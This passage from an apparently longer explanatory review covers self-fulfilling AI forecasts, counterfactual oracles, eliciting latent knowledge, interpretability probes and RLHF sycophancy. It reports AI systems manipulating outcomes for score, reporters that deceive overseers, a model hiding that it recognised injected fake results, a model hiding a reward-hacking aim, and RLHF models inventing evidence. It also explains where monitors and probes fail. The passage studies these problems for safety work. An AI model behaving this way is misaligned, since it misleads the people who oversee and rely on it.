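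For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the gap as small as they like. They use a scoring rule whose stakes grow exponentially with the announced probability, so that even small errors lower the score too much to be worth making. But to keep the gap in the first bank example below one percentage point, their formula penalizes a small misreport near two-thirds roughly 150 times as heavily as the same misreport near one half. A model trained this way might predict very badly around one half, where mistakes would hardly affect its score. The researchers prove that every rule that achieves the same accuracy has this defect.

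With three or more outcomes, the uneven repair is impossible too. For example, a central bank can raise its interest rate, cut it or leave it alone. Any proper rule for scoring forecasts of that decision leaves some minimum error in the worst case. When the forecaster's influence is small, this minimum shrinks no faster than the influence does.

The researchers also simulated forecasts with five outcomes, scored with the Brier score. They generated 1,000 random linear relationships between forecasts and events, and found the best-scoring and honest forecasts for the 948 for which the calculation finished in time. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, on a measure that combines the errors for all five outcomes, and more than 0.138 away in a quarter of cases. The random relationships were not estimates of how real depositors or voters behave, so these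 figures show only that sizeable errors can occur without a contrived example.

Honest forecasts can be troubling too. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, f has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%, and all three forecasts are honest. The Brier score gives the same expected loss, 0.09, to the 10% forecast, after which the bank will probably survive, and the 90% forecast, after which it will probably fail. The lowest expected loss on the curve is 0.054, which the forecaster gets by announcing that a run is certain, making the true probability 94.6%.

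### When training creates the incentive

These calculations show which forecast scores best, but a forecaster will make that forecast only if some process selects forecasts by how well they score after influencing events. Ordinary training on past data doesn't do this, because the outcomes are already fixed and training can only reduce the error in predicting them. If part of a model moved its forecasts towards 0 or 1 to make events more predictable, it would increase the loss, and training would tend to remove it.

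Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general theory that covers both situations. They write θ for a model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) for the data that the world produces when people act on that model's predictions. The performative risk is the model's average loss on that data:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss and Z is a case with its outcome. The model appears twice, once in making the prediction and once in producing the data. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible risk when each model is scored on the data it produces. It is performatively stable if no other model would have lower risk on the data that this model produces. In the first bank example, announcing 0 or 1 is optimal and announcing 0.5 is stable.

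Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of their parameters, the coin lands heads 70% of the time before the forecast has any effect. The stable forecast is about 72.2%, and announcing it makes the true probability the same. The optimal forecast is 75%, but announcing it makes the true probability only 72.5%.

Developers often retrain a model on the events that followed its earlier forecasts. Suppose the newspaper starts by announcing 0 for every bank. Runs occur at 20% of them, so the retrained model announces 0.2. That raises the rate to 32%, so the next model announces 0.32, which raises the rate to 39.2%. Each round closes 40% of the remaining gap to 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a stable point whenever the loss is well behaved and the data doesn't react too sharply to the model.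 In this example, retraining on squared error leads to 0.5, the forecast with the largest squared error, because each round fits the new model to past events, which its forecasts can't affect.

With Oesterheld and colleagues' curve, retraining leads the newspaper to forecast 10% if its first forecast is below 60%, and 90% if it is above. Nothing selects for predictability in either case, but whether the bank is likely to survive depends on an arbitrary first guess.

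Suppose the newspaper tries two forecasters on separate groups of similar banks and keeps whichever has the lower loss after a year. A forecaster that always announces 0 will average a loss of about 0.20, and one that always announces the honest 0.5 will average 0.25, so the newspaper will keep the dishonest one. The scoring rule is the same as before, but this time each forecaster's effect on its own banks counts towards its score.

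In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a story by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, people argue over whether a machine designed purely to predict will learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. Hudson lists several ways this could happen. One is competition between forecasters, as at the newspaper. A model could also contain a search that compares possible announcements by their expected scores, much as the table above does. Or developers could train a model only on historical data and then use it where it can detect that its forecasts affect events. The rules "state the probability" and "make the announcement with the best expected score" give identical answers on historical data, so developers can't tell from that data which rule the model has learned.

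That last possibility is difficult to rule out, but it is the most speculative. It would require a model that has learned to consider the effects of its announcements even though doing so never helped it in training. Hudson's experiments don't test this, because he gave his models the incentive directly.

A predictor might also produce self-fulfilling forecasts without modelling itself in detail. The forum post *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* considers one with only a rough, outside view of itself. Records might show, for instance, that banks tended to fail after the machine forecast trouble. It could then treat its own forecast of trouble as evidence for a worse forecast, without any part of it aiming at a better score.

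The incentive is therefore a serious concern for a forecaster that people select by its record on live events, but much less so for a model trained on archives. The Scientist AI proposal aims to separate training from the live effects of forecasts as a matter of principle.

### An answer that scores only when nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume a much more dangerous forecaster. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and seeks reward, and at least one of the answers it could give would lead people to release it from confinement. Their main proposal, the counterfactual oracle, can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

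Suppose the newspaper asks such an oracle about the bank. A random device erases the answer one time in a hundred. The other 99 times, operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then does anyone read what it wrote. If an erasure happens, no person ever sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits until the end of the month and scores it against the outcome. The reward is

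R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure E happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity that the newspaper asked about, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The best answer is then

o = E(F | E)

which means the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Readers can't affect the reward, because it is already zero whenever they see anything. The oracle has to answer before it knows whether an erasure will happen, so the answer that people read is the same one it would give to the automated scorer.

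The design depends on several precautions. The oracle must not be able to manipulate the scoring system. After an erasure, the newspaper must not put the same question to a second oracle, or the first will be forecasting a world in which depositors read the second one's answer. The newspaper must also keep the erasure quiet, since a blank space where the forecast usually goes could alarm depositors as much as a bad number. Some questions also need an expensive test. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if, after an erasure, somebody tries the treatment and the system can score the result.

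They tried the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies would make profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original figure plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if the network forecast 6.

The network learned only from the erased answers. Its squared error fell to zero on those answers but not on published ones, because publishing a forecast changed the result. For example, the network learned to forecast 6 for a company that would make 7.8 once people saw the forecast. Even with perfect learning, the average squared error on published answers would be about 19. An accurate public forecast for that company would have been 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

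The drawback of this design is that the oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so the forecast can be wrong once somebody does. If the bank has a 20% chance of a run when depositors hear nothing, the oracle announces 20%, and under the first formula, publishing that forecast raises the true probability to 32%. A reader who knew the formula could correct for this, but in real markets nobody knows the formula.

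A counterfactual oracle's drawbacks may be worth accepting when its forecasts are warnings. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, describes a teacher who might get her students to study more by not warning them of failure, since too many warnings that turn out "false" would give her a reputation for crying wolf. A forecaster scored on live events has a similar reason to avoid useful warnings. A counterfactual oracle can give the warning without hurting its score if people act on it. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that lead them to prevent the predicted events.

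Holtman also proposes a version that never erases a real answer. The oracle plans in an imaginary world where people always see a blank screen, then displays its answer in the real world. The system must therefore predict how people would react to a blank screen, which they have never seen. Holtman suggests that it could learn from times when the screen showed an answer to a different question, because that answer gave people no more information about the present question than a blank screen would.

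Operators of a large predictive model might try to get the same effect by conditioning it, which means describing an unusual world and asking what would happen in it. Hubinger and colleagues warn that asking for more useful predictions means conditioning on less likely circumstances, which adds risk. The model may infer that a malicious AI best explains the unusual world, and predict what that AI would write. The researchers still think conditioning on a good outcome can be much better than just hoping for one, mainly if the model assigns a low probability to such an AI already existing. A random erasure doesn't give the model a reason to infer a malicious AI, because a die roll is no evidence that one is writing.

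### Very short answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses its answer from a list that people have already judged safe, which in the extreme case is just "yes" and "no". This restriction leaves little room for threats or elaborate persuasion, and operators don't have to hide anything.

But it doesn't remove the incentive to change events. Suppose a regulator asks an oracle which of five banks is most likely to suffer a run, publishes the answer and rewards the oracle if it is right. Naming a sound bank could start a run there and earn the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this, and say that the worst questions for such an oracle are those whose answers can make an unlikely possibility likely. They recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. For example, an oracle could safely name next week's best-performing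 share if naming a share would never raise its price enough to change which one came first.

The short list does let people ask about things that are hard to score. To find the most promising of several research projects, people could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle based on how much better its choice did. But the oracle must optimize only for its next reward. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. The same problem arises if operators split a long answer between two oracles before scoring either half.

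### A forecast for each possible decision

Sometimes a forecaster can't give an honest forecast, because announcing any probability makes that probability wrong. Boeken and colleagues describe a government that imposes social distancing whenever the announced probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. If distancing always works and cases always surge without it, announcing a probability above one half leads to few cases, and announcing any other probability leads to many.

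The forecaster can avoid this difficulty by giving two forecasts, one of cases with distancing and one of cases without it. Both can be correct whatever the government decides, as long as the forecast affects cases only through that decision and nothing else influences both the decision and the cases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does something similar when it forecasts temperatures under different scenarios for air pollution. The method suits the hospital manager, who makes a single choice between a few rotas, better than the newspaper, which would have to account for the decisions of thousands of depositors.

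It also creates a new way to mislead. Suppose rota A has a 50% chance of meeting the hospital's target and rota B has a 25% chance. The manager will choose whichever has the higher forecast, and she scores only the forecast for the rota she tries. If the forecaster is honest, she picks A and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it announces 20% for A and 25% for B, she picks B and the expected loss is only 0.1875, because B is more predictable. Only the forecast for A is false, and she can't discover that from her records because she never tries A. The example comes from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single forecaster avoids this problem if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

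Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and giving each one its accuracy score minus the average score of the others. With two, one forecaster's gain is always the other's loss. Making the target easier to predict raises both accuracy scores equally, so neither forecaster gains from it. Suppose both say 20% for A and 25% for B, when A's true chance is 50%, and the manager always believes the more hopeful forecast for each rota. Either forecaster can do better by reporting the 50%. The manager will then choose A, and the honest forecaster's expected accuracy score will be 0.09 higher than the other's. If one forecaster exaggerates B's chances to get it chosen, the other can expect to score higher by telling the truth about B.

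Hudson proves that when no forecaster can score better by changing only its own forecasts, the manager picks the rota she would have picked if she knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that rota are honest. The forecasters gain nothing by lying about the rotas she rejects, although their forecasts for those needn't be accurate. He also proves that any scoring rule that has these properties and treats outcomes alike must be zero-sum in this way, so operators are unlikely to get these properties by accident.

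His experiments used an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and a simulated decision-maker. When he trained models on accuracy and the training accounted for how forecasts affected the decision, they became more accurate about the chosen action but sharply less accurate about the actions as a whole, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, both accuracy and results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than training that ignored the forecasts' effects on decisions.

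The main weakness is that Hudson's proofs assume all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In one version of the experiment, he gave a model slightly different predictions to compete with each other, and they stayed honest, but this was only in a toy environment. Another weakness is that the forecast can still influence any choice the rota leaves open. If the rota says only "move two nurses", for example, the forecast can affect which two the manager chooses. She could add detail in stages, and Hudson shows that even a very long list of actions needs few comparisons if she repeatedly discards half of it.

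Boeken and colleagues describe two methods that need only one forecaster. In one, the manager scores the forecaster mainly on how well the hospital does after she follows its advice. She adds a bonus for accuracy, but keeps it too small to make up for the points the forecaster would lose by steering her to the worse rota, B. This only works if her formula includes what she wants from the hospital. Ana's planner also scored reports by the outcome, but its formula left out her tyres.

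Their other solution is to remove unpredictability from the score. Suppose the newspaper makes the same forecast for 100 similar banks and counts the runs. From the count it can estimate the average Brier loss and the unavoidable part of that loss, then subtract the second from the first to estimate the error alone. Announcing 0 now has an expected loss of 0.04 and the honest 0.5 has an expected loss of zero, so the newspaper no longer has the original incentive to announce 0. Where several forecasts are honest, as on the curve with three fixed points, they all have the same expected loss, whether or not the bank survives. The newspaper also needs at least two comparable outcomes for each forecast or decision, because one outcome, such as a single bank run, isn't enough to distinguish a false forecast from bad luck.

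## A security system that may know more than it reports

Scoring a forecaster on accuracy requires a record of outcomes that operators can trust. For example, a newspaper that scores forecasts of bank runs can count the banks that failed. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked what happens when somebody can fake the record.

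The example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. People can't work the machinery well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI does it. A trained predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos. In the original story, the AI then carries out the actions. The difficulty is the same in tool mode, where a guard watches the predicted video and decides whether to approve the plan.

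Many of the plans are too complicated for the guard to follow, so he relies on the video. But the diamond would still look safe on video if a plan replaced it with a glass copy or let a thief feed the camera an old recording. More cameras would help against simple tricks, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that extra cameras would be enough against very sophisticated plans. They would also rather not have people in an arms race with their own security system.

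If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, its calculation must have taken the recording into account. Information like this, which a model represents internally but may not state in its answers, is called latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues don't define "knowledge" formally and consider only clear cases, in which the prediction depends on a plain fact about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

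### Two reporters with the same score

Developers could try to extract this knowledge by adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculation and answers questions in words. They would train it on cases where people are sure what happened and hope it stays honest in cases where people aren't.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture into human terms. For example, the predictor might track what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and gives the matching description. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and answers with what a person who saw them would conclude.

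Suppose the question is always "Is the diamond in the room?" and the developers have three training cases:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes in | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief walks out with the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photo over the lens, crookedly, and takes the diamond | A photo with a visible edge | No | No | No |
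| *Not in training:* a thief plays a flawless recording and takes the diamond | The diamond | None (a person would say yes) | No | Yes |

Both reporters get all three training cases right, so they have the same loss. A million more cases of the same kind wouldn't separate them, because whenever a person labels a case correctly from the video, both reporters give that same answer. They differ only in the last row, which is the kind of case the guard needs help with. Training might produce either one, and the developers couldn't tell from the scores which they had.

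### How wrong labels favour the wrong reporter

Perfect labels give the system no incentive to mislead, but also none to be honest in the last row. Real labels contain mistakes. Suppose the developers collect 1,000 cases, and in ten of them a thief fooled the camera, so the labellers wrote "yes" when the diamond was gone. The direct translator answers "no" in those ten and scores 99%, while the human simulator repeats the labellers' mistakes and scores 100%.

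Training would now favour the human simulator, because in those ten cases a false answer scores better than a true one. The labels record what people believed about the vault, which isn't always what happened in it. Nobody gave the system a goal that lying would serve. Unlike the bank forecaster's score, its score doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to a report, because the labels were complete before training began.

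When the human simulator falsely reports to the guard that the diamond is safe, the shared calculation still includes the theft. Karnofsky expected errors in a tool's calculation but no trickery in its display. Here the error is in the display, although the calculation is correct and no trickery is involved.

### Two repairs and their counterexamples

ARC looks for a training method that would work no matter how the predictor reasons. One researcher proposes a method, and another looks for a plausible situation in which that method would produce a dishonest reporter.

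One proposal is to have someone better informed write the labels. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what really happened. If the camera software has a hundred weaknesses, she might exploit number 9 while the observers think only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. They would label the case wrongly, so a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would lose points when scored against her correct label.

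But a reporter could imitate a more careful observer who checks for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter would match her labels perfectly, since her plan used only ideas people can understand. It would still miss an attack that relied on something no person knows, such as an obscure physical effect in the camera's transistors. AI assistants might teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues point out that explaining everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing than training it did.

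Developers could instead penalise each reporter for how much of the predictor's calculation it uses, as well as for its own calculation. The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the video. The direct translator can therefore answer as soon as the diamond's position is settled, whereas the human simulator has to wait for the video, which shows what people will see.

The counterexample involves a careful robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, then steals it only if he can do so undetected. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it isn't yet settled whether he will take it. A reporter could save time by stopping as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be there or that people will think so. In this case, it would report that the diamond is safe before the predictor had computed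 whether the robber took it. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty would encourage it.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a strategy that uses pairs of worlds with identical camera views, where the diamond is safe in one world and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter might vary its answers in some useless way, perhaps by changing its wording, and still give the guard the wrong answer.

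These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but it is much less clear how often one would. ARC rejects a method after a single plausible failure because it wants one that will still work on systems far more capable than people. An ordinary reporter trained on easy questions might answer hard ones honestly, and according to the report, some people who are optimistic about AI safety expect this. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The Scientist AI proposal, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes a partial answer.

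### Probes

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, observes that the most common way to investigate what a model knows is to ask it in some form. Some models write out reasoning steps before answering, but they were trained to produce those too. An operator who doesn't trust the reporter might prefer to examine the model's internal calculation.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns one list of numbers into another. These numbers are called activations. A probe is a small formula that reads one fact from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

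score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose the SmartVault had only two activations, which were (1, 4) and (2, 5) in two runs with a working camera, and (6, 4) and (7, 5) in two runs with a rigged one. A probe with weights (1, 0) and a constant of −4 gives negative scores to the first two runs and positive scores to the other two. A real probe may have thousands of weights, which a computer fits to labelled examples.

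Researchers usually validate a probe on held-out labelled examples. This shows that the activations contain something correlated with the label, but not necessarily that the model uses it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) makes this point and adds that each probe measures only the one concept a researcher chose, so probes miss anything that nobody thought to look for.

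A probe for the SmartVault would also have the problem with the labels. In every case that people can label, "the camera was rigged" and "a person would notice that the camera was rigged" are both true or both false, so a probe fitted to those cases might track either. A probe has an advantage over a full reporter because it is only a weighted sum, which is too simple to work out what a person would think. But if the model has already computed that, the probe could pick it up.

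### Microscope AI

Microscope AI is a proposal to use a trained network only as an object of study. The idea is usually credited to Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks. People would train a network on, say, protein data, examine what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves, without ever relying on the network's answers. This goes further than Karnofsky's tool because it removes reports as well as actions.

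It makes findings easier to validate. If a biologist finds an apparent rule about proteins inside the network, she can test it in a laboratory without relying on the network's own reports. Checking on the SmartVault's diamond is harder, because the plan might destroy the evidence.

The difficulty is reading the network at all. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens handing people the code of a simulation that contains our world. People might eventually find which parts of the code correspond to familiar things, and the match might "click into place". But the best predictor might have no part that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". The researchers suggest that training a future model to explain why a protein folds as it does could cost much more than training one only to predict the fold. Biologists might then have excellent predictions but understand very little of what produced them.

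### Turning activations into answers

Researchers have trained language models to answer questions about activations, which avoids fitting a new probe for every question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) run the model they want to examine on some text, copy its activations, and insert them into a second model along with a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The second model, called the activation oracle, is a copy of the first that has been trained to answer such questions in ordinary language.

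The researchers trained it on about a million examples of three kinds, and they knew the right answer to each. It answered questions about another model's instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about pieces of text, and predicted the words before or after the text whose activations it received.

Researchers tested the oracle on models with planted secrets. Twenty of these had learned to help a user guess a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. On models that followed hidden instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. These are useful gains, but an oracle that misses the secret word about four times out of five can't certify that a vault is secure. On one of the three kinds of secret, a method that never looked inside the model did better than the oracle.

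An oracle could also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, which would reveal no more than reading the text. To test this, the researchers taught models facts about 100 invented people and then gave them only "My name is" and a name. The oracle had to give, for example, the person's favourite food, which was not in the text. Accuracy on the openly available models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. So the oracles do extract some information beyond the text, but not reliably. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

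An activation oracle is also a reporter in ARC's sense, since it learned from questions with known answers and people hope it will generalise. The results with planted secrets are encouraging because its training included no models with secrets. But the researchers knew every secret and could check its answers, which nobody could do for a fact beyond human understanding. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrongly, and that it answers even when its confidence is low because they didn't train it to express uncertainty. It also doesn't explain how it reached an answer, so the mechanism behind the activations remains unknown.

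### Descriptions that must rebuild the original

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together without needing labelled answers. One model describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The pair scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

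This selection signal avoids the SmartVault's labelling problem because it doesn't reward a description for agreeing with what people believe. But it doesn't directly reward truth either. A description could help the second model in ways a human reader can't see, much as a private code would. The researchers report that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and, by their measurements, become more informative during training.

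It is hard to tell when a description is wrong. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description about dogs when the text was a baking recipe. The model probably wasn't computing anything about dogs, but the paper doesn't call the description false because it can't rule that possibility out. A good reconstruction shows that the description carried information about the activation, but whatever the second model fails to rebuild remains unread.

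### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues' method, published in July 2026, reads activations without training a second model to interpret them. They ask which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. To find out, they calculate how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would change the final layer, from which the model's next word is read off. They average this over many positions in a thousand pieces of text:

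J = average of (change in final layer ÷ change in this layer)

J is a large table of numbers called a Jacobian, so the method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It multiplies an activation by J, then applies the model's usual last step for choosing words, which gives a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out concepts that the model could put into words in many contexts, even if it never mentions them in this one.

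For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in its middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contained that word. The researchers then replaced the "spider" component of the activations with the one for "ant", and the answer changed to 6.

This kind of test is stronger than a probe's accuracy on new examples, because it shows that the model uses what the lens reads. Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They split the activation pattern for each concept into the part the lens can read and the rest. The readable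 part accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance. Swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

The researchers also found cases much like the SmartVault's. During a safety test, Opus 4.5 searched for recent research on the insides of AI models. The tester returned made-up results in which Anthropic, the model's developer, had disbanded its team for this research. The model's reply described invented progress and didn't mention these results. While the model was reading them, the lens had shown "fake", "injection" and "fraud". An operator who saw only the reply would not have learned that the model had recognised the results as fake.

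Another test used a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the software that scores answers during RLHF, and to hide this aim. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" as the model began its replies, even to unrelated questions like "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The testers knew what to look for, but someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to notice two suspicious words among many ordinary ones.

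### What the lens can't read

The lens shows words but not how they are related. If it displayed "diamond", "camera" and "fake" for a SmartVault plan, the guard couldn't tell whether the diamond was fake, the picture was fake, or the model had ruled out both. The lens also works poorly for concepts that take more than one word-like unit to name, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. It shows little that anyone can interpret in roughly the first third of the layers.

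A more serious gap is that models use some information that never appears in the lens. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue passages whose lines all had about the same length. The model broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared. Swapping these numbers changed the model's answer to that question but did not affect where it broke its lines.

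A vault's predictor might handle a rigged camera in the same automatic way. Asking about the camera could make the rigging show up in the readable part of the predictor's activations, as asking about line length did, but nobody has shown that this works for facts that people can't check. The readable part never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring this part would catch every dangerous plan, and they note that a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass it.

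### Using a reading without spoiling it

Even an accurate probe can fail if operators use it carelessly. Suppose a probe detects 99% of the plans that rig the camera, and the SmartVault's search considers 10,000 such plans. If the search discards every plan that the probe flags, about 100 of them remain. They all produce a perfect video, so the search may well rank one of them first.

The guard is better off if the search doesn't use the probe and he applies it only to the winning plan. If that plan rigs the camera and is no harder to detect than the others, he has a 99% chance of finding out. He then has to work out why the search chose it. If he just asks for another plan until one passes, he is repeating the first search by hand.

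## A chatbot trained on human approval

The SmartVault's developers labelled each case after it was over, so nothing the system reported could change a label. Developers of chat assistants instead have people read the assistant's answers and then say which ones they like.

Among widely used AI systems, a chat assistant that only answers questions is the closest to Karnofsky's tool, so researchers can now use real systems to test claims that he and Yudkowsky could only argue about.

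### From predicting text to pleasing raters

Developers begin with pretraining, which scores the model on predicting existing text, so readers' reactions don't affect the score. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If someone types a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because web pages contain both patterns. Pretraining doesn't specifically reward truth either, so a base model given a page of bad medical advice will tend to produce more of it.

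Developers then usually train the model to imitate good answers that people or other models have written, and after that they apply RLHF. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Raters are too slow to judge every answer the model produces in training, so developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. A common version assumes that

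P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores would each win half the time, and an answer one point ahead would win 73% of the time. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left alone, this could push the chatbot towards strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. Training maximises

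expected reward − KL(new model ‖ original model) / β

The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved, and β sets the pressure. A large β makes drifting cheap. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution to this problem, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to

original probability × e^(β × r)

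Real training only approximates this, but the formula makes it easy to see which answers gain.

### When most raters miss the error

Suppose the average wait falls by 25 minutes after the hospital manager changes her rota, and she asks a chatbot whether the new rota was the cause. The flu season had just ended, and waits fell as much at hospitals that kept their old rotas. The right answer is "Probably not", with the figures from the other hospitals, but the chatbot could wrongly answer "Yes, your rota saved each patient 25 minutes" and confidently explain how.

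Raters who check the other hospitals pick the right answer. Those who don't check pick the clear, encouraging one. If 70% don't check, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, above the right one. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 0.7/0.3. If the original model gave it 20% of the time, training has the following effect:

| Raters who miss the error | Wrong answers at β = 1 | At β = 3 | At β = 5 |
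|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 7% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 37% | 76% | 95% |

Training favors the wrong answer whenever more than half of the raters miss the error, and with enough training the wrong answer replaces the right one. Hiring more raters of the same kind wouldn't help, because the reward model would only learn the majority's preference more precisely.

Shapira and colleagues point out that training adds little to the frequency of an answer that the original model almost never gives. If the chatbot had started out giving the wrong answer 0.1% of the time, a β of 3 would raise that only to about 1.3%. They also analyse a cruder method, in which the system writes several answers and returns the one with the highest score. With ten attempts and a 20% chance of the wrong answer each time, at least one attempt is wrong 89% of the time. The system then returns a wrong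 answer, whether 51% or 99% of raters miss the error.

Researchers use the term sycophancy for the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. A chatbot could easily do this when answering the manager's question, since she would like her rota to have worked. Raters seem to reward sycophancy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues on preference data from Anthropic, in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often scored agreeing with the user above correcting them, and that this gap predicted whether training would make a model more sycophantic.

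### Approval without accuracy

The two-answer example assumes that raters miss the error. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how often real people miss models' errors before and after the models are trained with RLHF. They used ordinary RLHF methods and didn't tell the models to mislead anyone.

In their first task, a model answered questions about passages of several thousand words, choosing between two possible answers and writing an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward model built from ratings of such arguments, and once with a general one built from comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors judge answers from two chatbots. In the second task, a model wrote short programs. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that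 passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated their evaluators, who had mostly tested programs on a few simple inputs in a pilot study.

They then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, who had three minutes to judge each answer. They also hired 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which model had written each answer or program.

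| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but true accuracy barely changed. The evaluators did not put in less effort. When checking programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

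Their comments help explain the result. Before training, the reading model often defended wrong answers badly, for instance by arguing first for A and then for B. After training, it argued consistently for one answer and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model's code became harder to read after training, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

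Wen and colleagues also tried a probe fitted to their model's activations. It did little better than guessing at detecting faulty programs, although a similar probe had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Operators who validate a lie detector on planted lies may therefore overestimate how well it detects other lies.

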